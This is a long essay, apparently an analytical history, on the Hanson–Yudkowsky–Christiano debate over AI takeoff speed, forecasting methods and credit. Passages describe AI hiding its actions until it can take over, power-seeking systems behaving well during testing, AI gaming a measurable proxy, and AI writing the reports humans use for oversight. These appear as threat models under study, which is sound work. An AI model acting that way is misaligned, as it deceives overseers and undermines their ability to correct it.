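| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | just over 100% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before year 0, and the first one-year doubling comes right after, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. But growth becomes plainly abnormal only around year −2, three years before that one-year doubling is complete. Hanson's sketch in IEEE Spectrum had almost the same timing.

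### His reasons

Christiano relied heavily on incentives. He argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits. Investors would not pass up those profits. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he treated nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern in the history of technology.

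Christiano also had to answer Yudkowsky's example of chimpanzees and humans, where a small change to the brain had enormous results. He replied that natural selection had not favored chimpanzees that were good at technology or science, so easy improvements to those abilities could go unused for millions of years until selection happened to produce them. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees its sales leap overnight when it finally hires salespeople. AI companies are trying to make useful products all along, so they should find the easy improvements early. Alexander was convinced that the chimpanzee example should not count for much.

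Christiano thought AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research, so growth would start to accelerate earlier and from a lower level. He still expected growth to run away eventually.

The weakest step is the inference that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect on the world. Nate Soares of MIRI also thought that talking about "discontinuity" missed the main disagreement. In remarks reproduced in the LessWrong thread, he said he expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve along much steeper curves than the old ones. A search engine, for example, improves very quickly between not working at all and working a little. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the one before it, which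 is close to what Soares was describing.

Another commenter in the thread pointed out that even smooth progress could give one project a decisive lead, if progress is fast and the runner-up is two months behind. Smooth progress would lead to Hanson's world of evenly matched rivals only if the rivals also stayed close to the leader.

### The exchange of 2021

MIRI had said it lacked the time to write a full rebuttal of Christiano. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano then joined him to argue about it. In the log, the two struggle to find anything in the near future that they would predict differently.

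Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He did not deny that the fatal AI would have predecessors, but he thought a predecessor with 95% of the technology might have almost none of the impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions, and chimpanzees did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

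He gave several reasons why smooth progress in technology could have abrupt effects. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything. He returned to the example of the nuclear reactor, where a small change in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, has an enormous practical effect. He also argued that regulators would hold back useful AI for years but could not delay an AI that was ready to take over, so AI might never get the chance to double the economy first.

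Christiano replied by asking when AI would make people and machines together twice as good at AI research as people alone. He saw no reason for AI to contribute almost nothing until the day it became infinitely fast. He expected it to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and at that point its impact might take about a year to double. He gave an example in which research doubles in speed, doubles again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, the speed would grow without limit within a year of the first doubling. Yudkowsky had described the same kind of feedback loop in 1996, but his started with one machine rather than the whole field of AI research.

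He also expected much more competition by then. DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo, had pulled ahead in a game that few people had spent much money on. A company trying the same thing with general AI would face an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. But Christiano thought takeoff would very likely be abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

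Yudkowsky's best argument is about regulation, because it explains how AI could become more capable without a matching change in the economy. This is a stronger objection to Christiano's definition than to his view of how the technology will develop. AI could improve smoothly, and people could lose their last chance to control it, before world output had changed much. Yudkowsky's historical examples are less convincing because, as Alexander complains, both men chose comparisons that suited them.

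In the discussion that followed, Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one thing to disagree about, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that summer's six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

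Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one on questions like this. The medal is better evidence about how fast AI is progressing than about whether its progress is gradual or sudden. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the medal did not come from a sudden leap that summer.

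### Jumps in the history of technology

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to make the use of historical examples more rigorous. They collected long records of technological performance and looked for inventions far ahead of the earlier trend. In 2020 they reported ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress, at the old rate, all at once. They included the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which qualified for the length of its span.

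So large jumps do happen, and a sudden advance in AI would have precedents. But the list does not show how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. It also mixes very different kinds of event. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between countries, while an unusually long bridge over the Hudson mostly made travel easier. Yudkowsky's argument requires a jump in a very general ability, not just in one measure of performance.

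AI Impacts also applied Christiano's test to the history of world output, looking for a doubling that was not preceded by another doubling that took four times as long. It found one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the time people took up farming. That fits Hanson's growth curves, in which the switch to farming was sharp and the switch to industry was gradual. Oddly, the test may count the arrival of farming as a fast takeoff even though it took thousands of years and gave nobody control of the world.

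### How people could lose control gradually

Christiano fears that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong. In a 2019 post, *What Failure Looks Like*, he pointed out that it is easier to train a machine to improve something measurable than to train it to give people what they want. For example, a police department could train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the easiest way to do that might be to discourage people from reporting them. At first someone would notice and correct the problem. As AI systems came to run more of the economy and to write the reports that people use to check on them, such mistakes would become harder to notice and undo.

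He also thought that some systems might learn to seek influence for its own sake, because a system that seeks power has good reason to behave well during testing. If many such systems were running companies, power grids and armies, a war or some other crisis could make many of them fail at once. None of this requires one AI to get far ahead of the others.

Hanson replied to Christiano in a post called *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* and described the dispute in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He had taken Christiano to mean that smarter agents are much harder to control, and answered with the point about research on agents that he later repeated in Quillette. Christiano said this was not his argument, which baffled Hanson. Hanson understood him to be worried about a shift of wealth towards AI, but did not see why AI should cause a bigger or more sudden shift than other great social changes.

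Hanson and Christiano were partly talking about different things. Economists study agents who answer to courts and face rival firms, which limit the damage. Christiano was describing a world in which AI systems also do much of the work of those courts and firms. The economists' research therefore offers limited reassurance, though Christiano's account depends on people repeatedly failing to correct mistakes that have already cost them money.

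Competition can also make a gradual takeoff harder to steer. Alexander notes that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker AI systems and bring in governments, but nobody could direct the whole process, because companies and countries would all be reacting to each other. In a foom, one careful team might at least be able to do everything right.

### Where they agree with Hanson and where they part

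| Question | Hanson | Christiano and others who expect gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Will weaker AI come first and matter a lot? | Yes, through many small improvements | Yes, because investors will pay for it |
| Will many groups have powerful AI? | Yes, at similar levels of ability | Probably, though a short lead could matter |
| Will the economy show signs early? | Yes, growth will speed up over several years | Yes, with a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
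| How long will the transition take? | Roughly a decade | A few years is quite likely |
| When will it come? | Probably not for a century or more, he thought in 2019 | Quite possibly within a few decades |
| Will competition and law keep AI in check? | Mostly | Not if many AI systems have the wrong goals |
| Should people work on control now? | A few should, but most of the work can wait | Yes |

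Hanson and these researchers differ less than it seems over how long the transition will last. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of the process, estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's mental work to AI that could do all of it. He gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. If he counts only AI research instead of all mental work, the chances fall to about 30% and 70%. Hanson's decade is towards the slow end of Davidson's range.

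Christiano and Hanson disagree far more about dates. Christiano wrote in early 2022 that he saw about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Hanson's median for human-level AI was about 2150. Unlike Christiano's estimate, Hanson's would make it reasonable to leave most of the research to people who have not been born yet.

### Why early work might matter without a foom

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson wrote that he was "honestly puzzled" by experts who rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still wanted to work on AI risk right away. In his 2019 interview, he complained that many people had moved away from foom without offering a new reason to start work early.

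One reason is that most of them have not ruled out a fast takeoff. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave one about a one-in-three chance. Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff covers more than a foom, but his figure is still far above Hanson's estimate of less than 1%. Hanson accepts that a sudden takeoff would justify early work. Magnus Vinding, a writer who agrees with Hanson that growth will probably be widely distributed, notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that some people would focus on a single dominant AI even if it is less likely, because they think they could do more about it.

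Others think the danger is much the same at either speed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote a long restatement of the case for worrying, says in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* that his arguments do not depend much on whether takeoff lasts closer to a month or a decade. If nobody knows how to give a powerful AI the right goals, a slow takeoff mainly gives people more time to find out, and they may not use it well.

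Ten years is also short for governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that change would outrun institutions that rely on long debate and trial and error, and that some measures are possible only beforehand. The clearest example is an agreement to share power, which two countries may sign while neither knows which will be ahead. Once the leader knows it is winning, it has much less reason to sign. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares gradual but rapid progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is smooth and continuous but too steep to ski safely.

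These are good answers to the claim that people can simply wait, especially when the work is building treaties and institutions, which takes years whatever the technology looks like. They are weaker as a defence of detailed technical work on machines that do not yet exist. Alexander accepts this, and writes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should try to settle every technical detail in advance and the more they should work on steering governments and companies. Either Hanson had persuaded some of his opponents on that point, or they had reached the same view without him.

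### Who credited Hanson

Bostrom credited Hanson by name in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which takes its account of past growth from him, including his doubling times for foraging, farming and industry. But Bostrom used the figures to show that enormous accelerations are possible, and went on to argue, against Hanson, that a takeoff would probably be explosive.

Hanson gets less credit in the essays that share more of that conclusion. Christiano begins his by saying that "futurists have argued for years" about takeoff, without naming them. Yudkowsky's commentary quotes long passages from nearly every part of Christiano's essay, and none of those passages mentions Hanson. In his shorter post, Christiano refers readers to AI Impacts for more on the subject.

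Yudkowsky was the one who connected the argument to Hanson, and he meant it as a criticism. He wrote that the essay seemed to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, and that people who found it convincing were the sort who had believed Hanson. He later softened this by placing Christiano in a better-informed class than the people who used to agree uncritically with Hanson, but he still used Hanson as the example of how to be wrong.

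Alexander was more generous. He had read the 2008 debate as it happened, and wrote that "the gradualist torch" had since passed to Christiano, who revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. But he also thought Hanson's forecast of brain emulations had made his position less relevant. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a commentary that Alexander's post inspired, traces the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano roughly to 2018. That date is fair enough for those two, but a newcomer could easily conclude that the argument itself began then. Vinding, by contrast, credits Hanson by name and states the point on which they agree.

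Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* especially thanks Carl Shulman for "many of the core ideas" and thanks 27 people for feedback, including Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares but not Hanson. Hanson's absence does not show that Davidson ignored his work, because acknowledgements mostly record whom an author talked to. But the credit to Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, does show that one of its participants was at the centre of later thinking about takeoff.

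Grace is an even closer link to Hanson. Like Shulman, she once wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside him, and AI Impacts published its long interview with him. Christiano's readers could therefore find their way to Hanson through Grace. Hanson's questions about whether technology advances in jumps are also very close to the ones Grace tried to answer in her study of past technology, although each could easily have asked them without taking the idea from the other.

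Christiano probably worked out most of his argument for himself. It depends on what investors will pay for and how AI developers improve their products, and it doesn't rely on brain emulations or a list of growth modes. He also differed from Hanson on economic history, expecting growth to accelerate continuously where Hanson saw separate modes. But the 2008 debate was famous among the people Christiano was writing for, and someone writing an essay on the same question would normally have said who had defended a similar answer ten years earlier.

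A simple explanation for the omission is that researchers thank and cite the people they talk to, and by 2018 Hanson was no longer one of them. In 2022 he wrote that he no longer seemed to be part of the conversation, and he admitted in the same post that he had read only a small fraction of what others had written since he left it. Disagreement with his conclusions does not explain the omission very well, because Davidson thanked Yudkowsky and Soares, who disagree with Davidson at least as sharply as Hanson does.

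## Whether past growth or a model of the mechanism should guide forecasts

Christiano argued from incentives that takeoff would be gradual, while Hanson started from the record of past growth. Hanson's argument with Yudkowsky in 2008 was already in large part about which kind of reasoning deserves more trust. One LessWrong commenter later suggested that this question was the main division in the community, between "Hansonians" and "Yudkowskians".

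### Two ways to forecast a project

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. They could list the jobs, estimate how long each will take, and add up the times to get eight weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast based on how the parts of this particular case work. Or they could ask the builder about his last ten kitchens and learn that they typically took fourteen weeks. This is an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. It ignores what is special about their kitchen, but it allows for the late deliveries and rotten floorboards that people tend to leave out of their plans.

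Hanson took the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming "singularity" (here, a sudden jump in growth) took an inside view. People forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. For example, if a story has ten independent steps that are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

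Hanson based his outside view on a reference class, or set of similar past cases, of four transitions: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he projected much faster growth and "only a moderate amount of inequality" between those who start the next transition and everyone else. He predicted that people would explain why this case was an exception, as enthusiasts for internet companies had done before the dotcom crash, and he recommended listening to such explanations with "a wary open mind".

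The warning is sensible, but it applies just as much when a case really is an exception. If the couple were fitting a kitchen into a submarine, the builder's last ten jobs would not help them much.

### When the causes change

Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) argues that two things with one property in common need not share any others. He was criticising, among others, people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it was complicated and interconnected like a brain. Hanson objected in the comments that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may look causal to another who knows the relevant concepts. He thought Yudkowsky did not understand the concepts Hanson was using, or even realise they existed.

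When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought of his ideas as producing numbers. He explained why in his post *The Weak Inside View*. Engineers can calculate a path that no moon rocket has flown before because they understand the rocket well enough. For familiar kinds of project, where people tend to be too optimistic, he agreed that it is better to take the outside view and predict from similar past cases. But he thought neither method would work when the underlying causes are new. All anyone can do then is take what he called the "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one side.

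He illustrated the difference between similarity and cause with Socrates and the hemlock. One could predict Socrates' death from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from chemistry, since the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. Only the chemistry is much help in predicting what hemlock would do to a kind of creature that has never drunk it.

His main example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he was happy to extend the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of superintelligence, because the trend depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. He would be "downright indignant" if engineers thought a million times faster and progress did not speed up, though he did not claim to know by how much it would.

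This argument is persuasive, but Hanson already accepted its conclusion. The record of past growth he used also pointed to an enormous acceleration. Faster engineers would make faster progress, but that does not show that they would all work for one project. To show that, Yudkowsky needed his claims about secrecy and incompatible AI designs, where the arguments are much more evenly balanced.

The two men also agreed about method more than their posts make it seem. Hanson listed as common ground that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with fitting trends, and that long-term trends suggest what will happen, "but not strongly so".

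### One question and three reference classes

Yudkowsky's *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* calls disputes over which past cases count "reference class tennis". The commenter taw had put the intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which taw claimed had never come true. Hanson's class of growth transitions gave a completely different forecast.

The same thing happens with the question of how quickly machine intelligence will spread power beyond the people who first have it.

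| Reference class | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth modes, such as industry | Britain industrialised first but gained little on the rest of Western Europe | Rivals catch up, and many firms and countries share the power |
| Single inventions, such as nuclear weapons | The United States had the only bombs for four years, and nine countries have them now | One project leads for a few years, then a small group shares the power |
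| The rise of humans over other apes | Other apes never caught up, and many now depend on human protection | The first AI and its copies keep the power for good |

Each reference class is also open to dispute. The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world, so even such a monopoly may not lead to a single ruler. Most inventions are nothing like nuclear weapons. Douglas Engelbart's team, for example, invented the mouse and gained very little power from it.

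The rise of humans took far longer than a human lifetime, so it is better evidence for a permanent advantage than for a sudden one. Hanson also includes it in his own reference class as one of four transitions, and sees it as an early case in a series where being first has mattered less each time. Yudkowsky thought the closest comparison to a self-improving AI was the origin of life, and Hanson understood him to be adding the origin of human minds. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that reference class, though Yudkowsky could have asked the same about Hanson's.

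Another commenter on Hanson's 2008 post wanted to use a different set of transitions. Hanson replied that people should collect as much relevant data as possible and use statistics to find out which parts they can ignore. This would work for kitchen renovations, because there have been thousands of them. But there have been only a handful of transitions on this scale, and they differ in dozens of ways, so statistics cannot show which differences matter. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* doubted that either an outside or an inside view was justified for events so rare and complicated.

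The three histories turned out differently partly because of how easily others could get what the leader had. Chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, while a French manufacturer could buy a British steam engine. Soviet spies could steal bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium and a huge industrial effort. A forecaster choosing between these precedents has to answer a question about mechanism, namely how easily rivals could copy, steal or buy the leading AI.

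Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2008 debate. He argued that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI together already relies on reasoning about causes, and that to call them all singularities "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He was right that an outside view needs some inside view to get started, but this does not show that his own account of the causes was accurate.

### Hanson's rule about tested ideas

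Hanson disliked the distinction between deep and surface similarities and preferred to talk about abstractions, descriptions that keep some details and leave out others. A hammer's colour and texture do not affect how hard it is to carry, but they matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. Whether a similarity is relevant therefore depends on the question. For questions about machine minds, Hanson relied on concepts from the economics of growth, which he said thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

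In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that people can invent new theories far too easily, so they should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to remote ones. For example, an astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe should first look for that matter nearby. When companies asked Hanson whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but advised anyone who doubted the markets to test them on questions that would soon have answers.

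There is good reason to follow the rule, because someone who knows how events turned out can usually find a theory to fit them and may not be able to tell it from the true explanation. Fitting a theory to events that have not happened yet is much harder. Hanson's own theory does not fully pass this test. He admitted in IEEE Spectrum that it was less testable than theories in physics, though he pointed out that social scientists often make accurate short-term forecasts.

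Yudkowsky replied that even a theory that fits the past may be a poor guide to the future, because several others may fit equally well. Moore's Law could be a pattern in calendar time, a result of rising investment, or a result of how much thinking researchers do. Suppose transistor counts double every two years, and researchers then begin to think a hundred times as fast on the same budget. The next doubling would still take about two years if calendar time or investment drives the trend, but only about a week if thinking does. The record up to 2008 could not distinguish these explanations, because nobody had ever sped up researchers' thinking.

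He also gave an example of a trend that held while the forecast based on it failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the growth of computing power to predict that human-level AI would exist by about 2008. The largest computers of 2008 were more powerful than Moravec had expected, but human-level AI did not exist.

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to forecast well. But Yudkowsky's method has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky had written that even if he had watched the first molecule copy itself, he might have expected it to stop spreading at the edge of its tidal pool.

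Yudkowsky's better objection was that Hanson applied the rule unevenly. Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers added its own assumptions to the standard equations, and Yudkowsky asked, "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?" Hanson answered that he had used one of the simplest standard models, in which productivity rises with practice. Like most economists starting on such a problem, he had used a single number for labour that combined how many workers there are, how long they work and how fast they think.

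Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference. He argued that multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred would not let them do in one year what the original group could do in a hundred years, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

This exchange shows the limits of Hanson's rule. Economists had tested the parts of his model on human workers, but nobody could have tested them on workers that people can copy and speed up. His ideas still had a better record than the ones Yudkowsky had devised himself, but that advantage shrinks as the economy being forecast becomes less like a human one.

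### Why two experts on disagreement kept disagreeing

Both men knew Aumann's theorem, according to which ideally rational people with the same priors cannot knowingly disagree. It requires "common knowledge", a demanding condition in which each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In a summary quoted by Econlib, Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen explain that a rational person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". It should therefore move a listener even if the speaker gives no reasons.

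In *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky used a coin to show how this works and how it goes wrong. You have seen evidence that makes heads four times as likely as tails, so you tell a friend that the chance of heads is 80%. She has separate evidence, and replies that she now puts it at 25%, or odds of one to three. If she gave your evidence its full weight, hers must have favoured tails by twelve to one, and you should accept her answer.

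But if she thinks you are overconfident and counts your evidence as only two to one, her own evidence must have favoured tails by just six to one. If you are sure that your evidence was worth four to one, the combined odds of heads are four to six, or a 40% chance. (Yudkowsky gives 57% here, which does not follow from his numbers.) You and your friend now disagree only because she trusts your judgment less than you do.

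Yudkowsky thought that real arguments between would-be rationalists reach this point and then trail off "into psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three excuses people give for continuing to disagree. They say that the other person clearly has bad arguments, hasn't taken theirs into account, or trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists.

But Hanson added that if you know your opponent holds out only when he clearly has one of these reasons, then his holding out is evidence that you are the one at fault, and you should back down. You can carry on only if you think he does not see your persistence the same way.

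Hanson thought people who disagree should usually move towards each other's views. In a later comment on the post, he wrote that anyone who refuses to, and is less accurate on average as a result, is being irrational. If the two men had started from exactly 10% and 1% for a sudden takeover and met in the middle on a logarithmic scale, both would have said about 3%, but neither moved that far.

Hanson justified this by deferring to specialists, arguing that the growth Yudkowsky expected was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that specialists study the questions their own field needs answered, not necessarily those that matter for a self-improving AI. The theory of disagreement led them back to their original dispute, because they had to decide which field the question belonged to before they could decide whom to trust.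 Hanson was also not entirely consistent, since few economists would share his view that the world economy could double in weeks.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also had trouble understanding each other's claims, so they were far from the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires. Near the end of the debate, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or one doubling every two to three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right except perhaps at the very end. He expected several years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. When Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's position, he warned that he might have got it mostly or entirely wrong.

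### What evidence could favour one method

The most direct test would use old forecasts. A commenter on LessWrong suggested collecting questions from particular dates, along with the answers that different styles of reasoning gave then, and checking which answers were right. Yudkowsky had wanted to see such a record for cases where a trend and an argument about causes led to different predictions, but he struggled to think of even one such case. Outside views have a good record on ordinary projects, but that is only weak evidence of how well they would predict a change in who, or what, does the world's thinking.

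Future events could still count against either man, some more than others. Hanson gave his series of growth modes a substantial chance of breaking, so a break would surprise him no more than getting one or two heads in a row in coin flips. He considered a foom at least as unlikely as six or seven heads in a row. His claim that no single project will suddenly pull ahead is therefore a better test of his method than his growth figures are.

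Yudkowsky made predictions about the route to powerful AI as well as the outcome. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), he listed things that should not happen if his analysis was right. Programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human without it coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. There should also be no economy of specialised AIs that trade skills, each with good common sense in its own field but none able to do everything a person can. He thought Hanson expected something close to this second picture. He said it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability. The two methods therefore differ on things people could check well before any AI was able to take over.

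One of Yudkowsky's judgements about mechanism has already turned out badly. In 2008 he wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think made no more sense than building a computer "in the form of a little person" and hoping it would walk. A later reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* quoted the passage and said that it had aged poorly. Today's language models are neural networks. Yudkowsky's logic still holds, because resemblance to the brain would not have been enough without good training methods, huge amounts of data and far more computing power. But his understanding of intelligence had led him to dismiss the approach that worked. Hanson's trust in older AI researchers led him to expect brain emulations first, so neither method was a good guide to how people would build AI.

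## The exchanges over takeoff from 2011 to 2022

Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing about takeoff after 2008, but in shorter exchanges, often years apart. Over the same period, neural networks went from a minority interest in AI research to its main method, so the later exchanges could draw on evidence that neither man had in 2008.

### The Jane Street debate

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person for about ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm that had invited them both (*Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*). The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The motion left out how fast the world economy might grow because Hanson agreed that it could grow very quickly.

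Yudkowsky told the audience that Hanson was the strongest critic of a local takeoff "by around an order of magnitude". Hanson said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody should work on it, and that Yudkowsky seemed like a good candidate. He objected only to treating a local takeoff as the most likely future.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement that finds some deep insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. (Christiano later cited this passage when criticising Yudkowsky's predictions about how science works.) From his reading in cognitive science, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on cause and probability. He was sure it was more than one and fewer than a thousand, but admitted this was mostly intuition.

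Hanson replied that the basement scenario needs many powerful insights into architecture, because a machine that starts out knowing almost nothing has to overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. Both could be right if most of the insights needed are public and one team finds the last. But that team would keep its lead only if nobody else found or stole the last insight before its AI pulled ahead.

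Hanson compared a mind to New York City. Someone could build a better-designed city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but few people would move there. New York is powerful because of the huge number of people doing specific things in it, and he thought a mind was powerful because of everything it knows. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

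Yudkowsky asked why, if content matters so much, nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson answered that people have domesticated very few animals, and that chimpanzees willing to take orders could do many jobs, even in a laboratory. This explains why chimpanzees don't do routine laboratory work, but not why they don't make discoveries. Hanson gave a better answer a few days later, when he wrote that people with low IQs can't do top scientific work either, and nobody has shown that they lack some special piece of architecture.

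Yudkowsky complained that Hanson seemed to switch between two positions. Sometimes Hanson seemed to doubt that a machine could ever learn millions of times faster than people, and sometimes he seemed to accept that one could but expect many groups to reach that point together. Hanson did accept that far more powerful minds were possible, but he doubted that one or two innovations could produce such a mind all at once.

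They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said companies choose places like Silicon Valley knowing their secrets will leak, because they expect to learn as much from their neighbours. Yudkowsky replied that these leaks were a side effect of where people work. He couldn't think of any industry in which a few leading firms deliberately trade their discoveries with each other and keep them from everyone else. When Hanson asked why firms don't keep more secrets, Yudkowsky pointed out that the National Security Agency does so successfully.

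A member of the audience got them to agree that, all else being equal, a faster takeoff is more likely to be local. Hanson added that the speed has to be compared with that of the rest of the economy, since a year would be a long time in a world economy that doubles every month.

Hanson also volunteered a case that fits Yudkowsky's fears much better. A brain emulation, or em, that is almost right doesn't work at all, but one that works is as capable as a person and easy to copy. If computers were already cheap when the first em worked, its makers could run a huge number at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected affordable computing power to be the last requirement met. He was more worried that models of brain cells would come last, since it would be harder to predict when someone would get them right.

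Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, so Yudkowsky had lost thirteen supporters and Hanson seven. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates. The most noticeable change was that twenty fewer people took a side, and Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided.

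One reader in the LessWrong thread *Hanson debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* found Hanson "hugely more effective" in the recording. The reader said that Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's last point fairly before explaining why it didn't persuade him, while Yudkowsky tended to respond without doing so. The reader had been less sympathetic to Yudkowsky beforehand and wondered whether the impression was an illusion.

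### Hanson's afterthoughts

On 3 July 2011 Hanson wrote that the key question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. For a foom to happen, one team would have to find an insight that lets its AI search for further insights better than all other teams put together. The AI would then use each new insight to find the next, until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. He added that the general advantages of software, such as speed and easy copying, don't help to explain how one team's AI could get so far ahead, because every competing team has them.

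Part of Hanson's evidence came from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. When its progress slowed and then stopped, Lenat concluded that it knew too little and started Cyc to supply the missing knowledge. Yudkowsky had argued at Jane Street that Cyc was evidence against Lenat's theory, because fifteen years of added knowledge had not made it take off. Hanson replied that Cyc might still have too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. That reply makes it hard to see how much failure would have counted against the theory.

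Another of Hanson's reasons has held up better. He wrote that most successes in AI come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which fairly describes what happened to neural networks over the next few years.

### A complaint about analogies

The next exchange began with a June 2012 comment by Yudkowsky, which Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky complained that for Hanson the "one true analogy" was to the industrial and farming revolutions, and that he had never managed to talk Hanson out of it. He said he found it easier to talk to Bostrom, because they discussed what would happen if someone took a particular step, without insisting that it must resemble something in the past. One LessWrong reader replied that this was just another way to win at analogies, because Yudkowsky had put AI in the class of things that people should discuss in detail.

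Hanson answered in February 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy, or a law that history must repeat itself. He considered the past transitions a "useful if weak" guide. Dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but there have been only three large, lasting increases in the growth rate. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but he didn't think one more new factor was likely to cause a foom.

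If sixty new factors had appeared in that time, the three that sped up growth would give the next one a 5% chance of doing the same, before considering what kind of factor it is. Hanson accepted that the kind of factor matters, but wanted to judge it using categories that economists had already found useful. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that growth curves are random draws, since each process grows as it does for its own reasons. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the 5% is only a starting point and a machine that improves its own thinking is plainly not a typical new factor.

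A reader of Hanson's blog raised a different objection, that economic theory tends to predict foom and economists then adjust it to pretend otherwise. Hanson compared this to physics, where the standard equations give very wrong answers about the distant past unless physicists assume that the universe began in an unusually orderly state. He thought it was just as reasonable for growth experts to avoid models that foom, since models foom easily and reality apparently does not. But economists have no evidence about an economy in which machines do the research, while physicists have plenty about the past.

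According to LessWrong's reference page on the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to write the summary that ended up in the e-book. Muehlhauser was then running Yudkowsky's institute, so the institute was still putting work into Hanson's arguments.

### Hanson's response to *Superintelligence*

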